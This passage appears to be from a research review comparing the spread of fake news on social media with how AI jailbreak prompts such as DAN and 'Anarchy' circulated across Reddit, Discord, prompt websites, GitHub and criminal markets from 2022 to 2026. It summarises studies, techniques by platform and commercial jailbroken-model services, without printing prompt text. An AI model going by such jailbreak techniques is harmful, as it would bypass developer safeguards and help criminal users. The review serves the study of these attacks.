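In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched Twitter accounts to public voter records, which gave them 16,442 real people to study. They counted links to fake news sources, which they defined as sites that look like news outlets but lack their editorial standards. About 16 people, or 0.1% of the group, posted 79.8% of those links. The median person in this small set tweeted 71 times on a typical day, compared with 0.1 times for the median voter in the study.

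Sixteen people are too few to describe with confidence. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, repeated the analysis for the 2020 election with 664,391 voters. They found that 2,107 people, or 0.3%, accounted for 80% of the fake news links. Other political news was less concentrated, with 11,199 people posting 80% of it. Similarly, González-Bailón and colleagues estimate that less than 1% of Facebook users generated most of the misinformation in the Facebook data.

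These supersharers had an average age of 58; 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans. Grinberg and colleagues thought many of the 2016 supersharers probably used software to post for them. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found little sign of that in 2020 and estimated that at most 7% were bots. Three-quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets, apparently made by hand, so someone can dominate the spread of false news without writing much of it.

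About 5% of the voters in the study followed at least one supersharer, and supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news in those followers' feeds. Ordinary users may also influence the leading spreaders. Bovet and Makse (2019), in *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, analysed 30 million tweets with links to news outlets. They found that the most influential accounts sharing traditional centre and left-leaning news tended to drive the activity of Clinton's supporters, whereas the activity of Trump's supporters tended to drive that of the leading spreaders of fake news. A platform that assumed the largest accounts were the source of everything they posted would sometimes reverse cause and effect.

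Grinberg and colleagues used the accounts each person followed to estimate what that person had seen. After excluding the heaviest sharers and consumers of fake news, they found that people were no more likely to share a link from a fake source than one from a genuine source, provided that the source suited their politics. This seems to conflict with the 70% advantage for false stories that Vosoughi and colleagues estimated, but that study judged individual stories rather than whole sites and included the heaviest sharers. A small group may share false stories eagerly while most people are about as likely to share either kind, in which case an average probability for the whole population would describe very few people.

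### Friends who were alike already

All these studies record who shared what, but friends can share the same things without influencing each other, because people tend to befriend people like themselves (homophily). Suppose half the people in a town are gardeners, and 90% of each person's friends are in the same group as they are, gardeners or non-gardeners. An article about slugs is shared by 60% of gardeners and 10% of everyone else, and each person finds it independently. Someone whose friend shared the article still has a 49% chance of sharing it too, compared with 27% for someone whose friend did not.

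*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) estimated how much apparent contagion is due to homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected. It used daily data on the adoption of a mobile app among 27.4 million users of an instant-messaging network. It matched people whose friends had adopted the app with people who had no adopting friends but were equally likely to have some, given their characteristics and past behaviour. Cruder methods overestimated influence by 300 to 700%, and homophily explained more than half of the apparent contagion.

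Matching works only for traits that somebody has recorded. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2011) considers a trait that nobody has measured, such as a taste for risk. If the trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do, one friend's behaviour helps to predict the other's because both reflect the same hidden taste. Knowing who acted first doesn't solve the problem, since the keener friend may act sooner, and more data of the same kind doesn't solve it either. Researchers need either strong assumptions about the hidden trait or an experiment, which is why Centola's random assignment of "health buddies" was so valuable.

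Reshare records are better than records of adoption alone because they show that the person at least saw a particular post. They don't show whether the person would have come across the same thing elsewhere soon afterwards. Liang (2021), in *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades*, proposes that influence weakens and homophily matters more with each step away from the seed.

### Effort and social pressure

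Some online cascades require far more effort than a retweet. In *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?*, Cheng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook between 2014 and 2016. Some were ordinary reshares. In others, people added a frame to their profile picture, often to support a sports team. In nomination cascades, people completed a task and then named friends to do it next, as in the Ice Bucket Challenge, where they filmed themselves pouring icy water over their heads for charity. In volunteer cascades, people offered to take part and received a task from a friend, such as posting a song by a musician whose name began with a given letter.

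| How it spread | Cascades | Average delay between people | Exposures per adopter | Share of adoptions due to the best-connected 1% | Effect of a second exposure on the chance of adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshare | 34 | 23 seconds | 79 | 14% | lower in all 34 |
| Profile picture | 56 | 2.6 minutes | 160 | 37% | higher in 54 |
| Nomination | 5 | 12.3 hours | 6 | 3% | lower in 4 |
| Volunteering | 3 | 3.6 hours | 52 | 8% | higher in all 3 |

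When taking part required more effort, the spread slowed from seconds to hours. The best-connected accounts also mattered less, perhaps because a large audience helps with informing people but not with persuading them to do something tiresome. Nominations offset the effort with social pressure. A friend who publicly nominates someone will notice if that person does nothing, so each nomination was far more likely to succeed than a passing view of a post.

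As the last column shows, reshares behaved like a simple contagion. The chance of resharing even fell after the first exposure, presumably because people who had already ignored a post once were less interested in it. But easy actions don't always spread this way. Changing a profile picture was almost as easy as resharing, yet people tended to wait until they had seen others do it. Cheng and colleagues think this is because a picture stays visible and shows which group someone belongs to.

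Cheng and colleagues report a reproduction number close to 1.8 for all four kinds of cascade, but they count only participants who brought in at least one other person, so it is not quite the *R* of the cascade models. Averaged over all participants, the number for a finished cascade with one seed must be just below 1, because everyone except the seed has exactly one predecessor. All 98 cascades were also very successful, so they can show how large cascades differ from one another, but not how often a nomination game starts to spread. Eight nomination and volunteer cascades are also too few to support general rules with much confidence.

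### Crossing between platforms

Records from a single company cover only its own site. In *The Web Centipede*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) tracked links to mainstream and alternative news sites across Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They estimated how many posts on one platform resulted from posts on another, using a statistical model in which each post temporarily raises the rate of further posts, on its own platform and on the others, above a background rate. Two fringe communities, 4chan's politics board and a Reddit forum for supporters of Donald Trump, had a surprising amount of influence on Twitter for their size.

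The estimates depend on the order and timing of posts, so they are open to Shalizi and Thomas's objection. Two communities with the same interests may pick up a story from the same outlet, one a little later than the other. The model's background rate only partly accounts for this.

In *Hidden resilience and adaptive dynamics of the global online hate ecology*, Johnson, Leahy and colleagues (2019) mapped links between hate communities on Facebook and its Russian counterpart, VKontakte. The links joined communities across platforms, countries and languages. When a platform banned some communities, new links formed, sometimes creating a route back to the platform through another site. A link between two communities shows that content could pass between them, but not how much did or whether one person's post was enough to carry it.

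### Stories that come back

Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter*, followed 123 stories through about 2 million tweets and counted the separate peaks in attention. Some stories had a single peak, as the standard models describe, but others had as many as 31. Stories whose verdict lay somewhere between true and false tended to return most. Ambiguity was a better predictor than falsehood, although earlier work had suggested that false stories return more often than true ones. Kauk and colleagues suggest that people keep looking for confirmation when they are unsure.

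This result is tentative, because only nine of the 123 stories had a mixed verdict and the statistical models explained little of the variation. The evidence for repeated peaks is stronger, so a story that disappears after a week may return. Kauk and colleagues attribute many such fluctuations to events outside the network, which a model of person-to-person spread leaves out.

### Findings likely to hold for other content

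The rarity of large cascades is the safest result to apply to jailbreaks and unsafe AI behaviour, because it recurs across platforms, kinds of content and methods. It also means that a small dataset may contain no large cascades. At Twitter's rate of one in 4,000, a random sample of 1,000 items has about a 78% chance of containing no cascade that reached 100 people. A collection of well-known items would contain more, but only because it was drawn from items people had already noticed.

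Researchers probably also can't tell how something spread from its popularity. Goel and colleagues plotted the growth of a sample of cascades over time, and the curve for the cascade with the most viral structure looked almost the same as the curve for the one closest to a pure broadcast. To learn how an item spread, researchers have to trace who got it from whom, or at least find out whether most people got it from a few large accounts or popular pages.

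A few persistent sharers likely account for much of the sharing elsewhere too, though this is somewhat less certain because all the studies of it concern American elections, which give some people an unusually strong reason to post all day. Effort probably also slows the spread elsewhere, but not by the same amount, because the difference between 23 seconds and 12 hours comes from particular Facebook customs.

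The claim that false content spreads faster and deeper generalizes much less well. False content spread relatively quickly on Twitter but relatively slowly on Facebook, and its greater depth on Twitter was mostly explained by its larger cascades. For a new kind of content, it would be more useful to know how readily people share it, who has large audiences, and what the platform allows them to do.

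## How have jailbreak prompts spread among users and platforms?

No public dataset shows who got a jailbreak from whom. The closest substitute comes from Shen and colleagues, who recorded where and when people posted jailbreak prompts in the year after ChatGPT's release, then looked for prompts with similar wording. Later studies and news reports extend the coverage to September 2026, but none follows prompts from place to place in as much detail.

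### The first year

Shen and colleagues searched 14 sources: three forums on Reddit, six Discord servers (chat groups that people join through an invitation link), three websites that collect prompts, and two public datasets. One of the Reddit forums had 2.3 million members. Another, devoted to jailbreaks, gained 12,800 members in six months. Between December 2022 and December 2023, the 14 sources yielded 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreaks.

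On Reddit and Discord, Shen and colleagues mostly looked for posts that users had tagged with labels such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass", extracted any prompts in the communities' standard formats, and checked the results by hand. Three people classified a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost every time, so it is usually clear whether a prompt is a jailbreak. But the collection probably misses many jailbreaks. The search could easily miss an untagged post or a prompt pasted into the middle of a conversation, and it would certainly miss a private message.

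### Families of similar prompts

Shen and colleagues compared all 1,405 prompts in pairs to find out which were versions of each other. Their measure starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. "Garden" becomes "warden" with one change and "garment" with two. The usual way to convert this distance into a similarity score is to divide it by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1, which gives 0.83 for the first pair and 0.71 for the second.

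Shen and colleagues linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5. They then used the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding groups with more internal links than chance would produce, and found 131 groups. They call these groups "communities", but each is a set of related prompts whose posters may never have met.

Families defined by wording don't always match the history of an idea. If someone adds 1,100 characters to a 1,000-character prompt, the usual similarity score between the two versions is only about 0.48, so the new version could be placed in a different family even though it contains the whole original. The best-known early jailbreak, DAN (short for "do anything now"), asks ChatGPT to play a character who ignores OpenAI's rules. "Dan" is among the ten most characteristic terms of four of the 11 largest families, so people evidently rewrote the idea until the versions no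 longer looked alike.

Similar wording doesn't show who copied whom either, since two people may have taken a prompt from the same YouTube video. A prompt may also have circulated for weeks before anyone posted it in one of the 14 sources, so the dates in this collection are the earliest sightings and not necessarily the origins.

### Most families disappeared quickly

About 91% of the families contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, a small family came from two accounts in two sources and lasted 42 days. The larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days.

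Some of this contrast follows from family size, since a family of three prompts can't come from 24 accounts. Data collection also ended while some families were still spreading. One of the 11 largest first appeared in mid-August 2023, and people were still posting new versions on 17 December, so it lasted at least 123 days.

Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the prompts that work and drop the rest, and comments under the posts do often discuss whether a prompt works. But when the researchers tested a sample on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the smaller families succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 69% for the 11 largest. Many effective prompts evidently never spread widely, perhaps because few people saw them or because a better-known prompt already worked.

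The family that contains the original DAN prompt was the earliest and spread most widely. It first appeared on 8 January 2023, in a Reddit forum for sharing prompts of all kinds. Variants appeared in other Reddit forums and on Discord about a month later. The last variant dates from 11 October, and Shen and colleagues suspect that the family disappeared because of OpenAI's patches.

### Many people who post once

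The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which (78.7%) shared a jailbreak only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs do most of the sharing. But 28 accounts kept posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. Together they posted about 250 prompts, a little under a fifth of the collection.

The most prolific account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days. Its owner joined discussions of strategy and quickly adapted GPT-3.5 prompts to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. On another server, three accounts posted all 61 jailbreaks, so a few enthusiasts can supply a whole community even when most users elsewhere post only occasionally.

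Very few accounts, at most 35, posted jailbreaks in more than one source. The account totals for each source add up to 838, which is 35 more than the number of distinct accounts. The accounts that posted in several sources are the most obvious candidates for having carried prompts between communities. There could be others, because people often use different names on different sites, and anyone can read a prompt in one place and post it in another.

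All these figures cover people who post prompts but not those who only use them. They miss more of the activity than similar figures for a news story would, because resharing is the main thing people do with a story online, whereas a jailbreak is mostly useful to the person who tries it.

### From Discord and Reddit to the websites

Families of jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord. They tended to reach prompt-collection websites last, on average 23 days after the first sighting. The delay is consistent with people testing and revising a prompt in conversation before someone adds it to a collection, but it doesn't prove that the website versions came from those conversations.

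Prompt families that began on Discord took longer to spread to other platforms. One of them, which Shen and colleagues named "Anarchy" after one of its typical words, took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers think the delay may have been intentional, because they found Discord comments explicitly asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

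The first recorded Anarchy prompt dates from 3 April 2023 and the last from 9 September, only about two and a half weeks after the family reached Reddit. Publicity may have led to its end, as the people asking for secrecy feared, but a single case can't show that. The case does show that two communities can be connected even if a prompt takes several months to spread from one to the other. Many people may have been able to share the prompt on Reddit earlier but chose not to.

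Researchers found this family because someone eventually leaked it or because the server was open enough for them to join. A group that kept its prompts to itself would leave no trace in public sources, so the average delay across all families, including hidden ones, could be much longer than the measured average.

Until August 2023, Discord and Reddit together accounted for at least 62% of the jailbreaks in any month, but from September onwards, websites supplied more than 75%. Two of the largest families appeared only on FlowGPT, a site where users post prompts and tag them by topic. Shen and colleagues explain that people had begun to package a prompt with a model and offer it as a service on a website, using forums and chat groups to help advertise it.

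The change may look larger than it was. Of the three websites, AIPRM and JailbreakChat contributed nothing after June, so the whole shift comes from FlowGPT. At least three of the six Discord servers had also gone quiet by October. If their members had moved to a new server that Shen and colleagues weren't watching, the data would show a decline on Discord even though people were sharing just as much.

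### Collections and well-known jailbreakers

On websites like these, people can find a prompt without knowing anybody who has used it. Visitors to JailbreakChat, for example, could pick one with many votes. AIPRM, a browser extension with about a million users, let people run a listed prompt directly. AIPRM held only 25 jailbreaks, whereas FlowGPT had 405, from 254 accounts. When many people take a prompt from the same page, it spreads much as it would from a celebrity with a large following, and nobody needs to pass it along a chain.

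GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, has a similar role. A repository can hold dozens of prompts, and anyone can copy them all at once. Shen and colleagues did not include GitHub among their sources, so their figures don't measure how much people relied on it in 2023.

They also left out Twitter, which makes their data a poor guide to famous jailbreakers. The best known, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, built a large following there by announcing jailbreaks of new models soon after release. Pliny has also run a Discord server and kept a public collection on GitHub, so one person can reach several of these communities on the same day. We don't know how many followers use the prompts, or how many people would have found something similar without them.

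Some jailbreakers publish their discoveries because they have few alternatives. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer. Most existing reporting schemes require very broad confidentiality agreements, and the companies don't explain how they grade submissions. A researcher who wants credit or wants to warn others may find it easier to post the jailbreak publicly.

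### A snapshot from 2025

The PrompTrend project extends the record to cover January to May 2025. Gasmi and colleagues used automated programs to check Reddit, Discord, GitHub, Twitter and security forums every hour. The programs searched for keywords, and a language model then judged whether each match was relevant, which produced 352 candidates. The team discarded unreadable files and merged prompts with nearly the same meaning, leaving 198 techniques to test.

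| Where the prompts came from | Shen and colleagues, December 2022 to December 2023 | Gasmi and colleagues, January to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 469 (33%) | 85 (43%) |
| Reddit | 425 (30%) | 62 (31%) |
| Prompt-collection websites | 509 (36%) | not covered |
| GitHub | not covered | 36 (18%) |
| Security forums | not covered | 15 (8%) |
| Public datasets | 2 (under 1%) | not covered |

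Discord and Reddit were still important in 2025, but the table can't show whether either had become more or less important, because the two studies searched different places and counted different things. Gasmi and colleagues monitored Twitter, but it is missing from the results for 2025.

The platforms seemed to specialise in different techniques. About half of the Discord prompts relied on psychological manipulation, such as an emotional appeal, nearly half of the Reddit prompts used role-play, and two-thirds of the GitHub prompts used technical tricks. Discord's prompts also worked most often, in 2.8% of tests, compared with 2.1% for Reddit, 1.7% for the forums and 1.3% for GitHub. Gasmi and colleagues credit Discord's live chat, which lets people revise an attack together within minutes. But the differences are small, and people with more effective prompts may just prefer to share them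 on Discord.

Gasmi and colleagues go further and describe Discord as the place where jailbreaks originate before moving to slower platforms, but a snapshot like theirs can't support this. Their diagram of a jailbreak passing from a forum to GitHub, then to Discord and Twitter, and finally to Reddit is a hypothetical example. They also merged similar prompts, which removed many of the copies that would have revealed a route. They acknowledge that they left tracking spread over time to later work and covered only public forums in English.

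They also scored each technique's risk from 0 to 100, based on its potential harm, sophistication and popularity, and none scored above 47. They suspect that people keep the most dangerous techniques to themselves or share them only in criminal forums, which would mean that the public record covers only the milder jailbreaks.

### Jailbreaks have not clearly become more elaborate

If people kept improving one another's prompts, jailbreaks might grow more complicated over time. Jailbreaks from 2023 showed some sign of this. Those that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times as many as ordinary prompts. They tended to get longer each month, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT.

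By contrast, Creo and colleagues found negligible differences in 33 of 36 comparisons of complexity between successful jailbreaks, failed ones and normal conversations. They sampled about 104,000 of their 2.2 million conversations and compared each pair of groups on 12 measures, including the variety of the vocabulary, how predictable the words were and how much a reader would have to keep in mind.

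Of the other three measures, length showed the largest difference, with Creo and colleagues reporting a Cliff's delta of 0.20. This is the chance that a randomly chosen item from one group exceeds one from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. Ignoring ties, the user's text in a successful jailbreak would be longer than in a normal conversation about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

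They also found that what users wrote became neither more complex nor more toxic over time. This result comes from just one of their six datasets, WildChat, because the others had no dates or covered only short periods. They argue that human-made jailbreaks have a practical ceiling, perhaps because of linguistic or cognitive limits, and that talk of an endless arms race is exaggerated.

The two studies can both be right, because they measured different things. Shen and colleagues collected prompts that people had polished for others to reuse. Creo and colleagues used a toxicity test, which would also have counted many exchanges by people who had never looked for a jailbreak. Ordinary users may have kept typing much as before while a few enthusiasts wrote longer templates.

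The ceiling also matters less once people can copy jailbreaks. Someone who could never write a sophisticated jailbreak can still paste one, and Creo and colleagues warn that experts might develop attacks for laypeople to replicate. Whether jailbreaks become more elaborate in practice would then depend on how the best ones spread, which cannot be determined from the conversations the researchers studied.

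### The communities of 2026

Open Measures, which sells tools for monitoring fringe websites, has mapped current jailbreak communities. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, its researcher Ryan Aliapoulios says that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram, a messaging app with large public channels. They advertise on X, in posts that often link to Discord.

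This is a change from 2023, when the main places were Reddit, Discord and the prompt websites. Reddit, which has since banned a jailbreak forum, is not among the platforms named. But the map mostly shows how each platform is used, and gives little information about how many prompts pass from one to the next. Aliapoulios also calls his account of X "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

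Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms* describes Telegram as a main marketplace for international cybercrime, though it mostly discusses goods other than jailbreaks, such as stolen accounts. The company's *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some users are learning to make these images in private as the legal penalties for sharing them increase. The technique then spreads, while the images may stay on one person's computer. Some of the tools may not involve a jailbreak, since a person who runs a model at home can choose one without safeguards.

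Other security companies report activity in many of the same places. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens found jailbreak activity on forums, GitHub, Telegram and in direct messages between July 2025 and July 2026. Stevens writes that people at first copied prompts, which often didn't work, but that some now disguise their requests or route them between models. These methods sound more sophisticated than anything Creo and colleagues describe, but the people Stevens describes have criminal aims, whereas most of the 2.2 million conversations came from the general public.

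New models attract attention almost immediately. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes talk of alleged jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which came out on 9 June 2026. The next day, a Russian-language user was posting about Fable 5 on a dark-web forum, which requires special software to visit. Advertised jailbreaks may not work, and sellers have reason to exaggerate.

Figures from security companies are best treated as leads that need checking. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, repeats a finding by the security company Flashpoint that discussions of using AI for malicious purposes rose by 1,500% between November and December 2025. A rise from 10 discussions to 160 would produce the same percentage. The figure also covers every kind of malicious use, so it doesn't measure how much of the increase concerned jailbreaks.

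### Jailbreaks as a product

People were selling access to jailbroken models before the 2026 reports. Tech Policy Press' *Studying Black Market for Large Language Models* describes an earlier study of criminal AI services that linked 182 distinct jailbreak prompts to five public APIs, the interfaces that let other software use a language model. Customers pay for answers and may never see the prompts that produce them. This is a more commercial version of the packaging that Shen and colleagues noticed on websites in 2023.

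Some sellers of uncensored AI now deny using jailbreaks. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that researchers used two separate methods to trace a service called Kriminal to xAI's Grok. The service's code also mentioned Claude but did not show how the operators had obtained access to it. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes another subscription service, which its sellers promote as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Customers therefore can't tell much from a service's brand name about what they are using.

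A paid service built on a jailbreak prompt can reach many users without the prompt itself spreading. The owner has good reason to keep the prompt secret, since customers who had it could stop paying, and the model's developer might patch the jailbreak if it became public. A count of copies in public forums would therefore find at most one, however many customers the service had.

A jailbreak sold as part of a commercial service can still spread as a technique that others copy. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking hacker who built a commercial tool for probing computer systems on jailbroken Claude models. *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the same case, adds that other cybercriminals had begun to test the method and pass it on.

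## Do the cascade models predict how jailbreak prompts spread?

The cascade models only partly predict how jailbreak prompts spread. The record supports their predictions about the size of outbreaks and, in a weaker form, about who does the sharing. Prompts also cross between platforms slowly, as the models predict, but the reason for the delays is unclear. Nobody appears to have tested whether one exposure is enough, or whether the interventions based on the models would work. The record contradicts none of the five predictions outright, but it is thin enough that a failed prediction might have gone unnoticed.

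### Sizes: supported, with a complication

About 91% of the prompt families that Shen and colleagues found had fewer than nine prompts, while a few spread widely. Cascade models predict this kind of skew, but the simplest one can't produce these numbers. It assumes that each post leads to a random number of further posts, drawn from a Poisson distribution with the same average, *R*, for every family. If *R* is about 0.6, roughly 9% of the families with at least two prompts will reach nine, which matches the data. But only about one in 600 will reach 32 prompts, so a set of 131 families would probably contain none. Shen and colleagues describe five families that each came from 32 or more accounts.

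The families must therefore have differed in some way. Some prompts may have been more useful, or a few posts may have had far larger audiences. Audience size was the better explanation for Twitter cascades. A ranked list could also produce the skew, because a prompt near the top gets more visitors and so more votes. The sizes are consistent with a cascade but don't show that one took place.

They also count posts, and many more people use a prompt than post it. *WildChat* (2024), which analyses over a million conversations with a free chatbot, found that 531 users had tried the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompt. Shen and colleagues searched 14 sources and found only 39 accounts that had posted prompts from the original DAN family. The two studies may have defined DAN differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

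### Sharers: supported in a weaker form

Some accounts post jailbreaks persistently, as some do fake news, but they post a smaller share of the total. The 28 most persistent accounts made up 3.5% of those that posted jailbreaks and supplied a little under a fifth of the prompts. The 632 accounts that posted only once supplied about 45%. By contrast, 0.3% of the American voters in the 2020 study posted 80% of the fake news links.

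These percentages have different bases. The voter figures include people who never shared fake news, whereas the jailbreak figures cover only the tiny minority who posted a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues found 147 such accounts in the Reddit forum with 2.3 million members. Even so, one-off contributors clearly matter more for the spread of jailbreaks than for fake news. One likely reason is that a supersharer of news can repost other people's material with a tap, while writing a new version of a prompt takes some work.

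Counting posts may also miss some influential people. The jailbreakers interviewed for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) describe a team effort in which they borrow and adapt each other's prompts. One had written a blog post that collected other people's examples and added commentary. A post like that could introduce many readers to jailbreaking, but its author might look like an occasional contributor in a count of posts.

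### Crossings: slow, for uncertain reasons

A prompt should spread slowly between communities that share few members. The data fit this prediction, since very few accounts posted jailbreaks in more than one source, and prompt families took about three weeks on average to reach the websites.

But a delay depends both on how many people could repost the prompt in another community and on how willing they are to do it. Suppose three people belong to both communities, and each has a 1% chance per day of reposting the prompt in the second one. The average wait is about 1/(3 × 0.01), or 33 days. If the same three people have agreed to keep the prompt quiet and the chance falls to 0.25%, the wait is about 133 days. At that lower chance, it would take twelve people to bring the wait back to 33 days. The requests for secrecy on Discord suggest that reluctance explains part of the longest recorded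 delays, but nobody knows how large a part.

The evidence therefore supports the prediction of slow crossings, but the proposed cause, a scarcity of bridge ties, is untested. Gasmi and colleagues designed their monitoring system to identify the users and communities that link platforms, but left that analysis to future work.

### Exposures, homophily and interventions: untested

No published study appears to have counted how many times people saw a jailbreak before trying it, or measured how much of the apparent spread is due to homophily. That share could be considerable. People join a jailbreaking forum because they already want jailbreaks, so two members who use the same prompt may have had little influence on each other. The interventions are untested too, since researchers have not compared how a jailbreak spreads when a platform slows reposts and when it doesn't.

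There are good arguments on both sides about whether one exposure is enough. The case for simple contagion, in which it is enough, is that people can try a prompt alone, in seconds, without anyone knowing. Unlike joining a strike, using a prompt doesn't become more worthwhile when others do it too. People also don't have to wait for colleagues to try it first, as the doctors in Centola and Macy's example do.

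The argument for complex contagion is that many prompts fail, so users may want reports from several people before trying one. Pasting in a prompt is quick, but trying ten bad ones is tedious, and some users may fear losing their accounts. Suppose a success is worth five times the trouble of trying. A prompt that a user thinks has a 10% chance of working isn't worth trying, but it becomes worthwhile if reports from two other people raise that estimate to 40%.

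Websites blur the distinction between simple and complex contagion, because a page with 300 upvotes can show a reader 300 endorsements in one exposure. Votes can therefore provide reinforcement without the wide bridges that complex contagion normally needs. But when somebody copies the prompt to another forum, the votes aren't copied with it and it has to collect new ones, which could be another reason prompts spread slowly between forums.

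Trying a prompt is probably closer to simple contagion, at least for people with little to lose, because they might test it after seeing it once. Posting one may be different, because someone might share a prompt only after seeing other forum members share similar ones.

### A jailbreak has to work

A falsehood can spread without being true, because it costs people nothing to repost a false story they haven't checked. A jailbreak that fails gives its user little reason to pass it on. This is the main difference between the two, and it changes the formula for the reproduction number:

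*R* = people reached × share who try it × chance it works × chance that a successful user reposts it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A post reaches 200 people, of whom 5%, or 10 people, try the prompt. It works for 60% of them, or six people, and one in five of those reposts it:

200 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.2.

If each repost reaches 200 new people, the spread can sustain itself. If the chance that the prompt works falls to 0.3, *R* falls to 0.6 and the spread dies out.

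A basic rumour model has two factors, the number of people reached and the chance that each of them passes the story on. It could reproduce the example by setting that chance to 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.006. But this would combine two facts about people (the share who try the prompt and the share of successful users who repost it) with a fact about the AI model (the chance that the prompt works). Researchers can measure the chance of success in a laboratory without observing the network, and a vendor can change it for everyone at once.

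Laboratory estimates of that chance vary widely. The 11 largest families of prompts succeeded 69% of the time on an early version of GPT-3.5, whereas the prompts that Gasmi and colleagues tested in 2025 succeeded about 2% of the time. A 2% chance would make *R* 0.04 in the example. The 2% probably understates the chance, because it is an average over 71 ways of altering each prompt and nine models, including models the prompt wasn't written for. Only 17% of the alterations succeeded more than 2% of the time in more than one family of models, so a post may be useful only to readers who have the right chatbot.

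Users can partly make up for an unreliable prompt by retrying it. If a prompt works on 20% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries it three times has a 49% chance of at least one success.

There is less evidence on how many people try a prompt. About 900 participants answered questions on jailbreaking in the survey reported in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). Between 13% and 14% said they had jailbroken a chatbot for entertainment, and similar shares had done so to explore its limits or to get specific information. Jailbreaking is evidently not confined to a few enthusiasts. But the survey measured how many people had ever tried a jailbreak, while the formula uses the share who try a particular prompt when they come across it.

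The formula's most doubtful assumption is that only successful users repost. In the example, 190 of the 200 people reached never try the prompt. If 1% of them repost it, perhaps to look knowledgeable or to ask whether it works, they add 1.9 posts, more than the 1.2 from successful users. The jailbreak would then spread mainly as a rumour does. The importance of testing therefore depends on how often people share prompts they haven't tried.

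The evidence is mixed on whether testing affects which jailbreak prompts spread. People discuss whether prompts work, but the largest families of prompts were only slightly more effective than the rest. Testing could still be important, because people may discard most of their failed prompts before posting anything.

*WildChat* provides only weak evidence against testing. Of the seven most common jailbreak prompts in its data, "Do Anything Now" (DAN) had the most users but the lowest success rate, 16%. The prompt with the highest success rate, 71%, had the fewest users, 45. However, a prompt counted as successful if an automatic filter flagged the reply as toxic. The filter would usually flag sexual role-play but might miss a politely worded answer to a forbidden question. DAN was also already well known by the time of these conversations, and OpenAI had had months to respond to it.

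Repeated use is more informative. People used "Do Anything Now" an average of 4.4 times each, and they used the other relatively weak prompt, which succeeded 38% of the time, an average of 4.9 times. The five prompts that succeeded more than 60% of the time averaged between 5.7 and 18.5 uses per person. People may keep using a prompt because it works, even if they first tried it because it was famous. Seven prompts are too few to establish this, and a few heavy users could have raised some of the averages. The data also don't show who shared a prompt after using it.

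### Other explanations for the same pattern

Some similar jailbreaks may have no common source. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 92 people worked without contact with one another, and novices came up with strategies like those already in circulation. When the same idea appears in two places, people could therefore plausibly have discovered it independently. They could not plausibly have written the same several hundred words independently, and *WildChat* reports that many of the jailbreak prompts in its data were exact copies of ones found online. People clearly copied those prompts, but they could all have copied them from one popular page rather than from one another.

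An event can also prompt many people to act at once. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites an older study of 18 software flaws that attackers had used secretly. After the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. A chart of those attacks might look like an explosive contagion even if every attacker had learned of the flaws from the same announcement and not from other attackers.

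The release of a new AI model could have a similar effect, and jailbreak prompts were longest in the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. But those updates don't explain the origins of the largest families. Eight of the 11 first appeared between 8 January and 11 March 2023, and none appeared in June, September or November, the months of the updates. Families that started later had less time to grow, which weakens the comparison. The early cluster could still be a response to ChatGPT itself, which was a few months old and attracting many new users.

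Gaps in the collection are harder to rule out. If researchers find 30% of posts, a family of 20 prompts will appear on average as a family of six, so some of the small families may really be medium-sized. Missing posts can also create or lengthen a delay in the data. The prompts from JailbreakChat start only in February 2023, so a family that began on 8 January, as two of the largest did, couldn't appear in that part of the data for more than three weeks. That is about the average lag between a family's first sighting and its appearance on the websites.

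### A closer comparison: software exploits

Software exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, resemble jailbreaks more than rumours do. People can test both exploits and jailbreaks, vendors try to disable them, and enthusiasts share them on many of the same platforms. Exploits are also easier to trace, because most publicly known flaws have a unique label, called a CVE identifier, that researchers can search for instead of guessing whether two texts are versions of each other.

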